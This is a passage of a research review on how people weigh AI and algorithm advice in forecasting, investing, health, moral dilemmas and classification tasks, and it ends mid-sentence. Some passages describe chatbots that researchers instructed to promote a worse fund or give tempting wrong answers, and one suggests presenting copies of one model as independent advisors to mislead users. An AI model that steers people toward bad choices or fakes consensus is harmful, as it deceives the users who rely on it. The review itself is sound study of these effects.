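Noah Castelo, Maarten Bos and Donald Lehmann found in *Task-dependent algorithm aversion* (2019) that people trusted and used algorithms less for tasks that seemed subjective than for tasks that seemed objective. When the researchers made a task seem more objective, people became more willing to use an algorithm for it. The researchers attribute the reluctance to a mistaken belief that algorithms lack the abilities that subjective tasks require.

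Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, separates two reasons for rejecting an algorithm. People may believe it is less able, or they may simply dislike choosing it. In an online experiment, participants judged answers to objective and subjective economics questions, with varying information about whether a human or an algorithm had written each answer. Participants did not systematically favour the human answers. Judging a finished answer may be easier than deciding in advance whether to trust a source, because the reader can see what it says.

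*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis in *Psychological Bulletin*, pooled 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. It proposes that people prefer AI to humans only when they think AI is more capable at the task and see no need for personal treatment. When both conditions held, people favoured AI by an average of 0.27 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.37), and when either was missing, they favoured humans by 0.50 (0.37 to 0.63).

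These numbers are easier to understand as weights. In the photograph experiment, participants' weights had a standard deviation of about 0.36. If other advice experiments had the same spread, the effect in favour of AI would raise a weight by about 0.10, and the effect in favour of humans would lower it by about 0.18. But many of the pooled studies measured other things, such as whether job applicants thought an automated interview was fair or whether passengers trusted a self-driving car.

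The two conditions predict averages much better than they predict individual studies. In one analysis in the supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, studies that met both conditions had an average effect of 0.20 in favour of machines, but the range expected to contain 80% of new studies ran from −0.26 to 0.66. This implies that roughly three in ten such studies would find a preference for humans. When the researchers replaced perceived capability with how analytical a task is, the categories no longer predicted appreciation. In studies of analytical tasks with little need for personal treatment, people leaned slightly toward humans, by 0.20. An objective, logical task therefore seems to favour the machine only if people also believe the machine is good at it.

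That belief can change. The articles in the meta-analysis date from 2000 to 2022, before most people had used a capable chatbot, and a task on which AI once seemed incompetent may now belong in the favourable group. This flexibility is also a weakness of the theory, because almost any result can fit it unless someone has measured beforehand how capable people think the machine is.

Appreciation was also stronger when studies asked people what they thought of AI than when they recorded what people did. People who think well of a machine evidently do not always use it. Recent experiments with money suggest that a machine can still influence people who think poorly of it.

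### Estimates and forecasts

Appreciation of machine advice is easiest to find in numerical estimates. Besides their own results, Logg and colleagues cite work from the late 1990s on logic problems, in which participants agreed more with an argument when they thought it came from an expert system (a program built to imitate a specialist) than from a human.

A study of stock market forecasts found the opposite, although these forecasts are just as numerical and can be checked later. Gertjan Verdickt and Francesco Stradi showed 3,600 Americans forecasts for the S&P 500 index from human analysts, AI systems or a combination of the two. According to the University of Auckland's *Do investors trust AI for stock market predictions?* (2024), participants preferred the human experts. Women, Democrats and people who knew more about AI were more responsive to the AI forecasts. Perhaps people think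 markets depend on judgment that a program lacks. Whether their caution was a mistake depends on how well the analysts and the AI forecast the index.

Liu and Sinchaisri's experiment on municipal forecasts found no clear effect of the source. The fitted weights were 0.65 for the company's AI (95% confidence interval 0.42 to 0.79), 0.55 for the personal AI assistant (0.36 to 0.70) and 0.55 for the human expert (0.37 to 0.71). With only 69 participants, these estimates were too imprecise to rule out a difference as large as the one in Logg and colleagues' photograph experiment.

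When both AI recommendations appeared together, participants gave the company's AI a fitted weight of 0.37 and the personal assistant 0.28, and still gave 0.35 to their own first forecast. In some later rounds, the researchers set the two recommendations so that their simple average was exactly right, but participants' final forecasts missed by about 25 on average. Participants could not have known that averaging would be perfect, so these rounds are hardly a fair test of their judgment, but they do show how much of the error came from the way participants combined the numbers.

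Liu and Sinchaisri also measured whether people would make an effort to get the advice. In ten rounds, participants saw the personal assistant's recommendation only if they typed a code within a few seconds. They obtained it in 51% of rounds with a four-character code and 25% of rounds with a ten-character code. When they didn't obtain it, they had often tried and failed. Twenty of the 69 participants never obtained it and three always did. If people see advice a quarter of the time and give it a weight of 0.55 when they do, its average weight across all rounds is about 0.14. Experiments that show everyone the advice don't measure whether people would make the effort to get it.

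### Investment advice: what people prefer and what moves them

Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes, psychologists in Britain, tested whether people who prefer a human advisor also give less weight to a machine's advice. In their three experiments, published in *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin* in 2026, more than 1,250 participants first said whether they would rather get financial advice from a person or an AI, and most chose a person. They then made provisional investments with real money, received advice from a randomly assigned human or AI advisor, and could change the amount they invested. The advice influenced them to about the same degree whichever source it came from (Antipov, 2026, *Ненавидите нейросети?*).

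Musso and Kappes also measured trust in one of the experiments. People who trusted AI less were more likely to want a human advisor, but they were no less responsive to the AI's recommendations. An earlier poster by Musso and Kappes (2023) describes two experiments with this design, in which 138 people received advice over 32 rounds and 578 people over 26. With that many rounds, the result doesn't depend on one unusual decision.

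Musso and Kappes suggest that people can dislike AI for reasons that have little to do with whether a particular recommendation looks useful. That is plausible, and such people need not be inconsistent. They may prefer a human because they want to ask questions or hold someone responsible, and neither is a reason to ignore a sensible number once they have seen it. But the researchers did not test whether the AI's advice was accurate or profitable, so equal influence could mean that sceptics sensibly overcame a prejudice, or that they followed poor advice despite their scepticism.

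*AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (2025) found an even larger gap between preference and behaviour. In three experiments with 1,176 participants and money at stake, people followed investment recommendations from ChatGPT more often than those from a financial professional, and were more satisfied with them. Yet when participants could choose their advisor, most picked the professional. They did not foresee how they would react to the AI's advice. Because the recommendations came from the sources themselves, unlike the identical numbers Logg and colleagues used, participants may have been responding to the content of the advice as well as its label.

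The wording of advice can matter as much as its source. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) wrote the same facts, figures and recommendations in the neutral, analytical style of an AI, the structured style of a financial planner and the chatty style of an online forum. They showed these texts to 285 Americans with a correct label, a false label or no label. The planner's style scored better than the AI's on nine of ten ratings, including how far people said they would rely on the advice, and still scored better on eight when the texts had no label. Correct labels changed the ratings little, but people rated the AI-style text as better, and better suited to the situation, when it had an expert's label than when it had none. These are ratings of short texts, and the experiments by Musso and Kappes give a good reason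 not to treat ratings as a measure of influence.

Feelings about the advisor also matter when the human is someone people know. According to PsyPost's *Simple anthropomorphism can make an AI advisor as trusted*, people accepted investment advice from a romantic partner more readily than advice from an AI, mainly because they felt the partner cared about their financial well-being. Giving the AI a name narrowed the gap. In a field experiment on investment advice, *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025) found that adding a human to an AI-based service helped largely because the human's presence made the advice more emotionally appealing. The extra weight people give advice because of a name or a friendly face is unrelated to how accurate the advice is.

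One recent experiment used a task with a right answer. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, asked participants to choose between two imaginary index funds, one of which paid more in every possible outcome. Some participants first talked to a chatbot running on GPT-5 mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models. When the researchers told the chatbot to promote the better fund, the share of correct choices rose by more than 20 percentage points. When told to promote the worse fund, it reduced the share from 64% to 34%, according to Evidence Investor's *When AI financial advice misleads by design* (2026). Human advisors who earned money for steering people also succeeded, but significantly less often. Telling participants that the chatbot belonged to a bank with a stake in their choice did not weaken its influence.

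In this experiment, the machine clearly had more influence than people did, and its influence was harmful whenever the advice was bad. Participants could have worked out the better fund from the payoff information, so they should have given no weight to advice to buy the worse one. The experiment is weaker evidence about the effect of labeling advice as human or machine, because a chatbot and a paid human may argue with different skill.

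The right weight to give machine advice is harder to determine for ordinary investing. King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026) reports that most of the language models in a comparison recommended safer portfolios than professional advisers did, with little reduction in long-term volatility. This caution could cost an investor up to £42,000 for every £100,000 invested over 20 years, but the advisers' fees erased much of their advantage. A saver who prefers either a professional or the cheaper machine is therefore not obviously wrong.

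### Medical and health advice

Older research on medicine found a preference for human advice. Logg and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Promberger and Baron, in which people imagining themselves as patients followed a recommendation to have an operation more often when it came from a doctor than when it came from a computer. Logg and colleagues point out that it is unclear how much weight a single expert should get, so the difference can't show that the participants were wrong. A patient in 2006 might reasonably have expected a doctor to know more about their case than a computer did.

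With current chatbots, the same preference for human advice would be harder to justify on quality. Nielsen's *AI Stigma* describes research in which participants were less willing to follow advice if they believed an AI was involved. Yet in a separate comparison, evaluators who did not know the source rated ChatGPT's answers to medical questions above doctors' about 80% of the time. Ratings of written answers are only a rough guide to whether following them would improve anyone's health.

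Labels may also have less effect in practice than in experiments that draw attention to them. *Marking an informational text as AI-generated does not influence its ratings* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a German experiment in which an AI label on a short text about nutrition made no meaningful difference to what readers thought of it. But only about 42% of those who read the labelled text reported that it had mentioned a source, which suggests that many overlooked the label. The experiment can't show whether those readers would have minded that the text was labelled as AI-generated if they had noticed.

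### Taste, morals and personal dilemmas

People have tended to prefer human advice in matters of taste. Logg and colleagues cite studies in which participants relied on friends more than on recommendation software for books, films and jokes. Participants in their own studies of songs and dating, whose results seem to conflict with this, were predicting other people's reactions. A song's place on next week's chart is a question of fact, and averaging many people's forecasts is a good way to answer it. But a friend may be better than a program at predicting whether I will enjoy the song, since that depends on me. Logg and colleagues accept that it may be reasonable to trust a close friend on such questions.

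Studies of moral behaviour have found little sign that people are averse to machine advice. In an experiment by Bernd Irlenbusch and colleagues, participants rolled a die and could earn more by lying about the result. BlueSky Thinking's *AI bringing out the worst in humans since 2022* reports that advice encouraging dishonesty increased cheating whether it came from a human or an AI, and that knowing the source made no difference. Advice to be honest had no effect from either source. Advice changed behaviour when it gave people an excuse to do what paid best. In the donation experiment by Maier and colleagues, participants thought better of the chatbots than of the human advisors but donated no differently.

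For personal dilemmas, people may also care why an advisor recommends something. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, 121 people answered a questionnaire about their values, then read eight dilemmas, such as whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or stay home to prepare a presentation. The researchers prepared the dilemmas with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Each participant saw replies from three chatbots. One recommended the option that the participant's values favoured and gave reasons based on those values. Another recommended the same option but gave reasons based on a competing value. The third argued for the opposite option, with reasons based on the participant's own values.

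Participants most often wanted to consult the chatbot that shared their values but recommended against the option they were thought to favour (40% of choices). The chatbot that matched both their values and their favoured option received 31%, and the one that matched only the option received 29%. This suggests that people asking for advice do not simply want agreement. But the researchers inferred the favoured option from the questionnaire without asking participants what they would do, so some of the supposedly contrary advice may have matched what a participant was already inclined to do.

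The preference for contrary advice did not carry over when participants considered using the same chatbots for new tasks. Many also refused to use any of them, and they refused more often when the chatbot would have more control. Participants refused to consult one in 12% of cases, to let one draft a message for them to check in 27%, and to let one act for them in 38%. The comparison between consulting and acting is the cleanest because both involved the same six situations. Esade's *Not all AI is created equal*, which summarises an analysis of 440 experiments on consumers, likewise reports that many people hesitate when AI moves from helping to deciding. Whether people will hear a machine's advice is therefore a poor guide to whether they will let it decide. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* recorded which chatbot people would choose but not whether their decisions changed, so it can't show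 how much weight they would have given any of the advice.

A source effect alone does not show that people gave advice the wrong weight. Showing that also requires a right answer and some evidence of how good the advice was, and few of these experiments have both.

| Task | Finding | Can the study say whether the weight was right? |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing a man's weight | Logg and colleagues: 0.45 for an algorithm, 0.30 for people | Yes. Both were too low for an average of 415 guesses |
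| Estimating from one guess or 314 | Logg and colleagues: 0.34 for the algorithm, 0.24 for one person | Yes. The best weights were about 1 and 0.5 |
| Forecasting municipal quantities | Liu and Sinchaisri: no reliable difference between sources | Only partly. Forecasts had right answers, but the researchers wrote the advice |
| Investing money | Antipov, on Musso and Kappes: most prefer a human, but both sources have similar influence | No. They did not test the quality of the advice |
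| Choosing between two funds | Greubel and colleagues: a chatbot steers people more than human advisors do | Yes. One fund is always better |
| Reading about nutrition | Hedrih: an AI label barely changes ratings | No. It measured opinions of a text |
| Reporting a die roll | BlueSky Thinking: dishonest advice increases lying from either source | No. The advice concerned honesty, not a fact to estimate |
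| Personal dilemmas | *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*: many prefer shared values with a contrary recommendation | No. There is no right answer, and the study measured choice of advisor |

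## When do people give machine advice too little weight?

Berger and colleagues collected ten datasets that can show whether people underweight a machine's advice. The datasets cover more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. Participants diagnosed skin lesions and colonoscopy growths; tried to spot deepfake videos, false headlines and fake hotel reviews; sorted book and beer reviews into positive and negative; or predicted whether offenders would be rearrested. The machines' accuracy averaged 77%.

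In 21% of all cases the machine disagreed with the person and was right, and people adopted its answer 34% of the time. In another 13% it disagreed and was wrong, and people kept their own correct answer 80% of the time. That 80% doesn't by itself show good judgment, because people also rejected two-thirds of the right advice.

These pooled figures imply that this caution makes people less accurate. People and machines disagree on 34 of every 100 cases. The machine is right in 21 of those, and people end up right in about 7 of the 21. The machine is wrong in the other 13, and people end up right in about 10 of them. Overall, people get about 52% of the disagreements right. Always following the machine would get about 62% of them right, which would raise accuracy over all 100 cases from about 74% to 77%.

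These averages combine very different tasks, so they don't describe any one dataset. In six datasets the researchers could compare the same person's answers with and without advice, but in the other four they had to infer acceptance rates by comparing separate groups. The colonoscopy doctors gave their second diagnosis at least two weeks after their first, so some may have changed their minds for reasons unrelated to the machine.

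### A second person instead of advice

Berger and colleagues compared giving people machine advice with a method they call the hybrid confirmation tree. In this method, a person and a machine judge the case independently. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who also doesn't see the machine's advice, breaks the tie. Nobody has to decide whether to trust the machine, but the people have to be reasonably good at the task.

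The researchers simulated this method by pairing the unaided answers of people in each dataset. It was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people advice (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). Well over half of the cases behind that estimate are rearrest predictions, where the gain was large. The unweighted average of the ten gains is 3.4 points. The method was more accurate in every dataset, but in four of them the interval around the gain included zero. It needed a second person in 20% to 49% of cases.

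| Task | Machine | Machine's accuracy | Gain over advice (points) | Cases needing a second person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | Support vector machine | 87% | 6.7 | 49% |
| Rearrest | Logistic regression | 67% | 5.8 | 38% |
| Skin lesions | ResNet-18 image classifier | 83% | 4.7 | 35% |
| Deepfake videos | Winner of the Deepfake Detection Challenge | 78% | 4.6 | 42% |
| Melanoma | ResNet50 image classifier | 80% | 3.3 | 33% |
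| News headlines | ChatGPT 3.5 | 52% | 3.0 | 48% |
| Colonoscopy, experts | Diagnostic AI | 79% | 2.2 | 20% |
| Book reviews | RoBERTa text classifier | 84% | 2.2 | 22% |
| Colonoscopy, non-experts | Diagnostic AI | 79% | 1.1 | 25% |
| Beer reviews | RoBERTa text classifier | 84% | 0.3 | 30% |

The gain from using a tie-breaker comes from cases where the machine is right and the first person is wrong. Tie-breakers gave the machine's answer in 71% of these cases, about twice as often as people who received it as advice accepted it. But when the machine was wrong, tie-breakers rejected its answer only 47% of the time. They therefore let through about 7 of the 13 machine errors per 100 cases that the first person would have avoided, while people who receive the answer as advice let through fewer than 3. A hospital that worries most about harm caused by the machine might reasonably prefer to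 use it for advice, even though that is less accurate overall.

In the pooled figures, tie-breakers get about 21 of the 34 disagreements right. Always siding with the machine would do as well without a second person. The argument for a tie-breaker is therefore strongest where a human has to approve every decision, or where nobody knows in advance whether the people or the machine will be more accurate.

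The benefit of the tie-breaker method also depends on people's skill, especially the tie-breaker's. In the six datasets where the same people worked with and without advice, Berger and colleagues divided participants into thirds by their accuracy without it. Compared with receiving advice, the tie-breaker method added 8 points for the weakest third, 3.2 for the middle and 1.9 for the strongest. When the tie-breaker came from the strongest third, the weakest third gained 17 points and the strongest 5.6. When the tie-breaker came from the weakest third, all three groups did 1 to 3 points worse than with advice. Berger and colleagues suggest saving senior staff for the disputed cases.

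These differences between skill groups are probably somewhat exaggerated. The researchers ranked people using the same answers they then used to simulate the method, and participants in the deepfake experiment had judged only about ten videos each. Some of the people ranked strongest must have been lucky, and would do worse as tie-breakers on new cases.

The method may look less attractive as machines improve. Suppose Anna from the earlier example, who is right 70% of the time, has an equally accurate colleague to break ties between her and the machine, and all three make errors independently. With an 80% accurate machine, they would be right 83% of the time, compared with 75% when Anna takes advice in her usual way. With a 95% accurate machine, they would be right 89% of the time. That is 10 points better than Anna would do with the same machine's advice, but 6 points worse than the machine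 alone, because a colleague who is right 70% of the time would decide nearly a third of the cases.

*The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) tested the method on six datasets, including geopolitical forecasts. The method was up to 10 points more accurate than a majority vote among people and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgments.

### When would more acceptance help?

Lai and Tan's experiment with hotel reviews is the clearest case of underweighting. The classifier was right 87% of the time and people working alone 51%, so people could have done far better by accepting more of its advice, even without telling the good advice from the bad.

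Telling people how accurate the classifier was raised their scores by nearly 13 percentage points. Of two groups in the same experiment, the one that saw only the classifier's answers did 6.7 points worse than the tie-breaker method, and the one that was also told its accuracy did 6.0 points better. Even the informed group probably failed to use much of the advice. If errors were independent, the tie-breaker method would score about 70% on this task, which would put the informed group at about 76%, still well below the classifier.

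The tie-breaker method did worse than advice only on these reviews, where a tie-breaker is almost guessing and can make little use of a good machine's answer. Berger and colleagues compared the method with 16 versions of advice that added explanations or other information about the machine. The method was more accurate than 11 of them, about as accurate as two and less accurate than three.

On book reviews, by contrast, people were more accurate than the classifier, at 88% against 84%. If their errors were independent, they would disagree on about 24 reviews in 100, with the person right on 14 and the machine right on 10. Always accepting the machine's advice would lower the person's accuracy to 84%, and always rejecting it would leave those 10 errors uncorrected. Participants' response bias was already close to neutral, so encouraging them to trust the machine either more or less would have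 achieved little. They needed to get better at discriminating between its right and wrong answers. Someone with neutral bias can still give too little weight to the machine's right answers and too much to its wrong ones in the same session.

### Why do people hold on to their first answer?

Perhaps people underweight advice because they don't know how good the adviser is. Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* with 89 people, who judged which way a cloud of dots was moving and then saw an artificial adviser's answer. The researchers generated the advisers' answers from each participant's own performance, not with a trained AI model. They made most advisers as accurate as the participant, one 20 points more accurate and one less accurate.

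In the first experiment, participants' first answers were accurate 46% of the time and the advisers' answers 45%, so a weight of about 0.5 on the advice would have been right on average. Participants gave the advice a weight of 0.36, even though they saw the correct answer after every trial and estimated that the advisers were as accurate as they were. In a second experiment, the researchers also told participants both accuracy figures before each block, and the average weight was 0.35. When these participants had the more accurate adviser, their final answers were 4 points less accurate than the adviser's and 10 points less accurate than if they had made the best use of their information.

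Ignorance therefore can't be the whole explanation, although it may matter more for people who see no feedback. That might be why a statement of accuracy helped so much with the hotel reviews. Overconfidence also contributes. In the first experiment, participants put their chance of being right at 69% on average, when it was actually 46%, and across both experiments the more overconfident people discounted advice more. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that people who were more confident in their first answer were less likely to adopt an AI's (odds ratio 0.58), even after allowing for whether each answer was correct. But the weight of 0.36 is close to the average of 0.39 that Bailey and colleagues found for advice in general, so the cause probably has little to do with machines in particular.

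*Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* provides evidence against the idea that people favour their own answer because they know the reasons for it. In one version of the study, about life expectancy, 84 people didn't notice that their estimate for one country had been replaced with their estimate for another. They moved only 26% of the way back to their real estimate, not much further than the 20% they moved toward the advice on questions without a swap.

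People might instead invent reasons for whatever answer they believe is theirs. Inventing reasons should take time, but participants who had to answer as quickly as possible held on just as firmly to the answer they believed was theirs. Participants in these experiments thought the advice came from other people. A less direct test for machine advice is to show people the machine's reasons, which should make them more willing to accept its answers. Berger and colleagues found that explanations did not consistently increase acceptance across their datasets.

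The swap also makes it hard to explain the result by commitment to a particular number, because participants defended a number they had never given for that country, simply because they believed it was theirs. Other evidence on commitment is mixed. *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* points out that people discount advice even when they receive it before seeing the task, and so have no first answer to anchor on. But *Vigilant conservatism* cites work by Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel in which people who could not form their own opinion used other people's with little bias. Both findings make sense if people discount advice when they have an opinion of their own, whether or not they have stated it.

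When people see AI advice seems to affect how much weight they give it. In *First Impressions* (2026), people read user reviews and an AI summary of them. They agreed with the summary more when it came first, and often didn't change their opinion when it came after the reviews. But people who have already read the reviews may learn little from a summary, so keeping their opinion could be sensible.

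Some people reject machine advice because others can see how often they take it. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 freelancers to categorise images with AI recommendations and offered the best of them better-paid work. For some workers, an evaluator saw only their accuracy. For the rest, the evaluator also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer. Workers switched in 30.5% of cases when this was private and 26.2% when it was visible. Their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%, because they accepted fewer recommendations without being more selective about which ones.

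The workers knew that the evaluator had been told to judge only how accurate they would be on the same task with the same help. Telling them that the evaluator had heard about their good track record made no difference. They had reason to worry, because when Almog later had some of the workers rate each other, the raters penalised three extra accepted recommendations slightly more than one wrong answer, even though their pay depended on choosing an accurate partner. Workers seemed to fear that relying on the AI would suggest a lack of confidence in their own judgment. A companion experiment, *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), found that people used AI recommendations less when others could see them do so, even if neither money nor reputation depended on what the others thought.

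Of the explanations tested directly, concern about appearances is the only one that researchers have varied experimentally among people using real AI recommendations. But it can't explain why people underweight advice in private, as Zonca and colleagues' participants did. The role of responsibility is harder to assess. A doctor may feel that abandoning a correct diagnosis is worse than missing the machine's better one, but Almog's workers risked losing a contract, not harming a patient, so their behaviour is weak evidence about how doctors feel.

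### Do people still underuse newer systems?

The 34% acceptance rate is weak evidence about people who consult a current chatbot before thinking about the question themselves. Nearly all the machines in Berger and colleagues' datasets were specialised classifiers that give an answer and perhaps a probability. The one chatbot, ChatGPT 3.5, was an unusually poor advisor. It was unsure about 65% of the true headlines, and the researchers counted "unsure" as wrong. All ten experiments date from 2024 or earlier, and in six of the datasets people judged the case before they saw the machine's answer.

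The best-known summary of the older research, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), has similar limits. It pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better than people, and better than people alone by 0.46 when people were better than the AI.

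Vaccaro and colleagues describe two experiments by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same design and an AI with 73% accuracy. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all of its answers. On bird photographs, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. A general habit of keeping one's own answer could also produce some of this pattern, since it causes few errors when that answer is usually right.

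Later work has qualified the finding of an overall loss. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect when they included only studies from 2022 and 2023. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers in the meta-analysis and found that participants were told whether their answers were right in only 10. Results tended to be better in those studies, but none of them varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between the studies could be responsible.

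In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published an update in *AutoAnalysis* that was restricted to generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the results. It covers 420 papers, nearly all of them new. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse (0.18 to 0.52) than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. More capable AI has evidently not removed this loss. But only 171 of the 1,955 results include the AI's performance alone, which the second comparison requires. The average loss also doesn't show whether people accepted too much of the AI's advice or too little, since either can cause it.

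*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) measures underuse and overuse of AI advice separately, in a study of teams answering questions with help from AI systems. Teams missed only 3.9% of their opportunities to adopt a correct AI answer, and wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right. They were still slightly too cautious, but far less so than participants in Berger and colleagues' datasets. But when one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer, the team failed to take available correct advice 64.5% of the time.

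## When do people give it too much weight?

People often ask a chatbot a question before they have an answer of their own, and it replies in fluent sentences. In several recent experiments, participants did this with a chatbot that the researchers had made unreliable. They followed it readily, and many got questions wrong that they would have got right alone. In most of the experiments that found underuse, by contrast, people had already judged a case before they saw a classifier's answer.

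### Questions that people would otherwise leave blank

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants in total. Everyone got the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could leave a question blank or write "I don't know". Some also had access to an AI tool, and the researchers had picked questions that it almost always got wrong.

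The AI was Step 3.5 Flash, a language model from StepFun. It answered live in the first experiment. In the other four, participants saw its recorded answers, three for each question. The recorded answers gave a pirate ship's figurehead as a boar, a crocodile or a wolf, when it is a sea monster or a griffin. Three stronger models that the researchers tried in July 2026, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, did better. They all failed on the hardest question but were often right on the others.

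| Study | AI's answer appeared | Paid for accuracy | "I don't know", without AI → with AI | Correct, without AI → with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | On request | No | 36% → 6% | Not reported |
| 1b | On request | No | 44% → 3% | Not reported |
| 2 | On request | No | 17% → 1% | 28% → 10% |
| 2 | On request | Yes | 21% → 2% | 33% → 17% |
| 3 | On request | No | 32% → 2% | 28% → 11% |
| 3 | On request | Yes | 41% → 8% | 27% → 16% |
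| 4 | Automatically | No | 35% → 1% | 27% → 7% |
| 4 | Automatically | Yes | 39% → 7% | 27% → 14% |

Access to the AI almost eliminated "I don't know" answers in every study, with the largest fall, from 44% to 3%, in Study 1b. Accuracy among unpaid participants fell by about two-thirds on average, from 27.5% to 9.2%. Replacing "I don't know" with a wrong answer doesn't change the number of right answers, so the AI's answers must also have replaced right answers that people knew or could have worked out.

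Participants with AI scored about as well as if they had copied all its advice. Two of the AI's 18 recorded answers roughly match answers the researchers accepted, so someone who copied them all would have scored between 6% and 11%.

Participants in Study 2 also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Unpaid participants without AI averaged 30, close to their accuracy of 28%. Those with AI averaged 76 and were right 10% of the time. Among paid participants, average confidence was 38 without AI and 74 with it.

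Paid participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for a blank. With AI available, payment raised accuracy by about 7 points on average. It also made people ask for advice a little less often, on 4.9 questions instead of 5.4 in Study 2 and on 4.5 instead of 5.3 in Study 3. Marcoccia and colleagues had expected AI to weaken the effect of payment on "I don't know" answers, but found no sign of this.

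Even paid participants rarely left a question blank when they had AI, although the payment rule made it better to do so when they were less than 50% sure of the answer. The results of Study 3 imply that paid participants with AI lost about 36 cents over the six questions and those without it lost about 3 cents, while anyone who left every question blank would have lost nothing.

### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

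Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose answers people can check for themselves. In the test's best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents.

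Some participants could consult OpenAI's GPT-4o in a chat window beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it give, at random, either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. In the first experiment, with 359 people in a university laboratory, those without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with it solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong.

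People consulted the chatbot on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed it 93% of the time if it was right and 80% if it was wrong. The 80% overstates its influence, because many people would have reached the chatbot's wrong answer alone, and nobody recorded an answer before consulting it. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm.

Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt the AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They counted a case as surrender whenever someone consulted the chatbot and followed a wrong answer. Across their three experiments, this happened in 73% of the cases where the consulted chatbot was wrong. People overrode it and were right in 20%, and were still wrong after overriding it in 7%. But you can't tell from a final answer how much thought went into it, so someone who checked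 the chatbot's reasoning and missed the flaw would also count as having surrendered.

The second experiment gave some people only 30 seconds per puzzle. They solved fewer puzzles, but the time limit didn't clearly change how well they told the chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones. In the third, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery ticket for each right answer and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the control group, and accepted slightly more of its right ones (92% against 88%). They had become better at telling the two apart, since suspicion alone would have made them reject more of the right answers too. The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback, which also showed people that the chatbot made mistakes.

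Participants with money and feedback were better at telling right advice from wrong, but wrong advice still lowered their success rate. They solved 64% of the puzzles when they had no chatbot, but only 46% when the chatbot was set to be wrong.

### Several advisors that agree

*More Isn't Always Better* tested what happens when AI advisors agree. Its 348 participants each made 50 predictions about people's incomes, whether defendants would reoffend, or whether speed daters would want to meet again. They answered, saw advice from one, three or five AI advisors, and then answered again. Each advisor was a decision tree, a simple model that sorts cases by a series of questions, and GPT-4o wrote an explanation for each piece of advice. Each advisor was right on exactly 70% of the cases, compared with 64% for participants' first answers.

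Three advisors made people more accurate than one on two of the three tasks, and five brought no further gain. The number of advisors had little effect on how often people switched answers, but people switched much more often when the advisors agreed with each other. With three advisors, people who disagreed with the majority on incomes switched to its answer 84% of the time when the panel was unanimous and 44% when it was split. When they had been right and the majority was wrong, they kept their answer 21% of the time against a unanimous panel and 60% against a split one. Their confidence rose after unanimous advice and fell after split advice.

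A single dissenter weakened this influence on two of the tasks. When five advisors all agreed about whether a defendant would reoffend, people switched in 67% of disagreements, compared with 38% when one of the five dissented.

Giving a unanimous panel more weight is reasonable, but how much more depends on whether the advisors make independent errors. If three independent advisors, each right 70% of the time, agree on a yes-or-no question, they are right about 93% of the time. If they are copies of one another, they are still right only 70% of the time. The decision trees had learned from the same data, so they presumably fell somewhere between these cases, and participants had no easy way to tell where. Someone could exploit this to mislead users by presenting several copies of one model as separate opinions.

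The experiment randomly assigned people to panels of different sizes, but whether the models agreed depended on the case. Models probably agree more on clearer cases, so some of the difference between unanimous and split panels may come from how clear the cases were.

### Does a friendly chatbot stop people checking?

A chatbot's warm tone could make people trust it enough not to check its answers. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions and a chatbot based on GPT-4.1. The chatbot's first answer to each question appeared automatically, and half of these answers were right. For some participants, the chatbot opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis and emotional language, while the others got the same information in a neutral tone. Everyone could search the web or use other AI tools, and a browser extension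 recorded the pages they visited.

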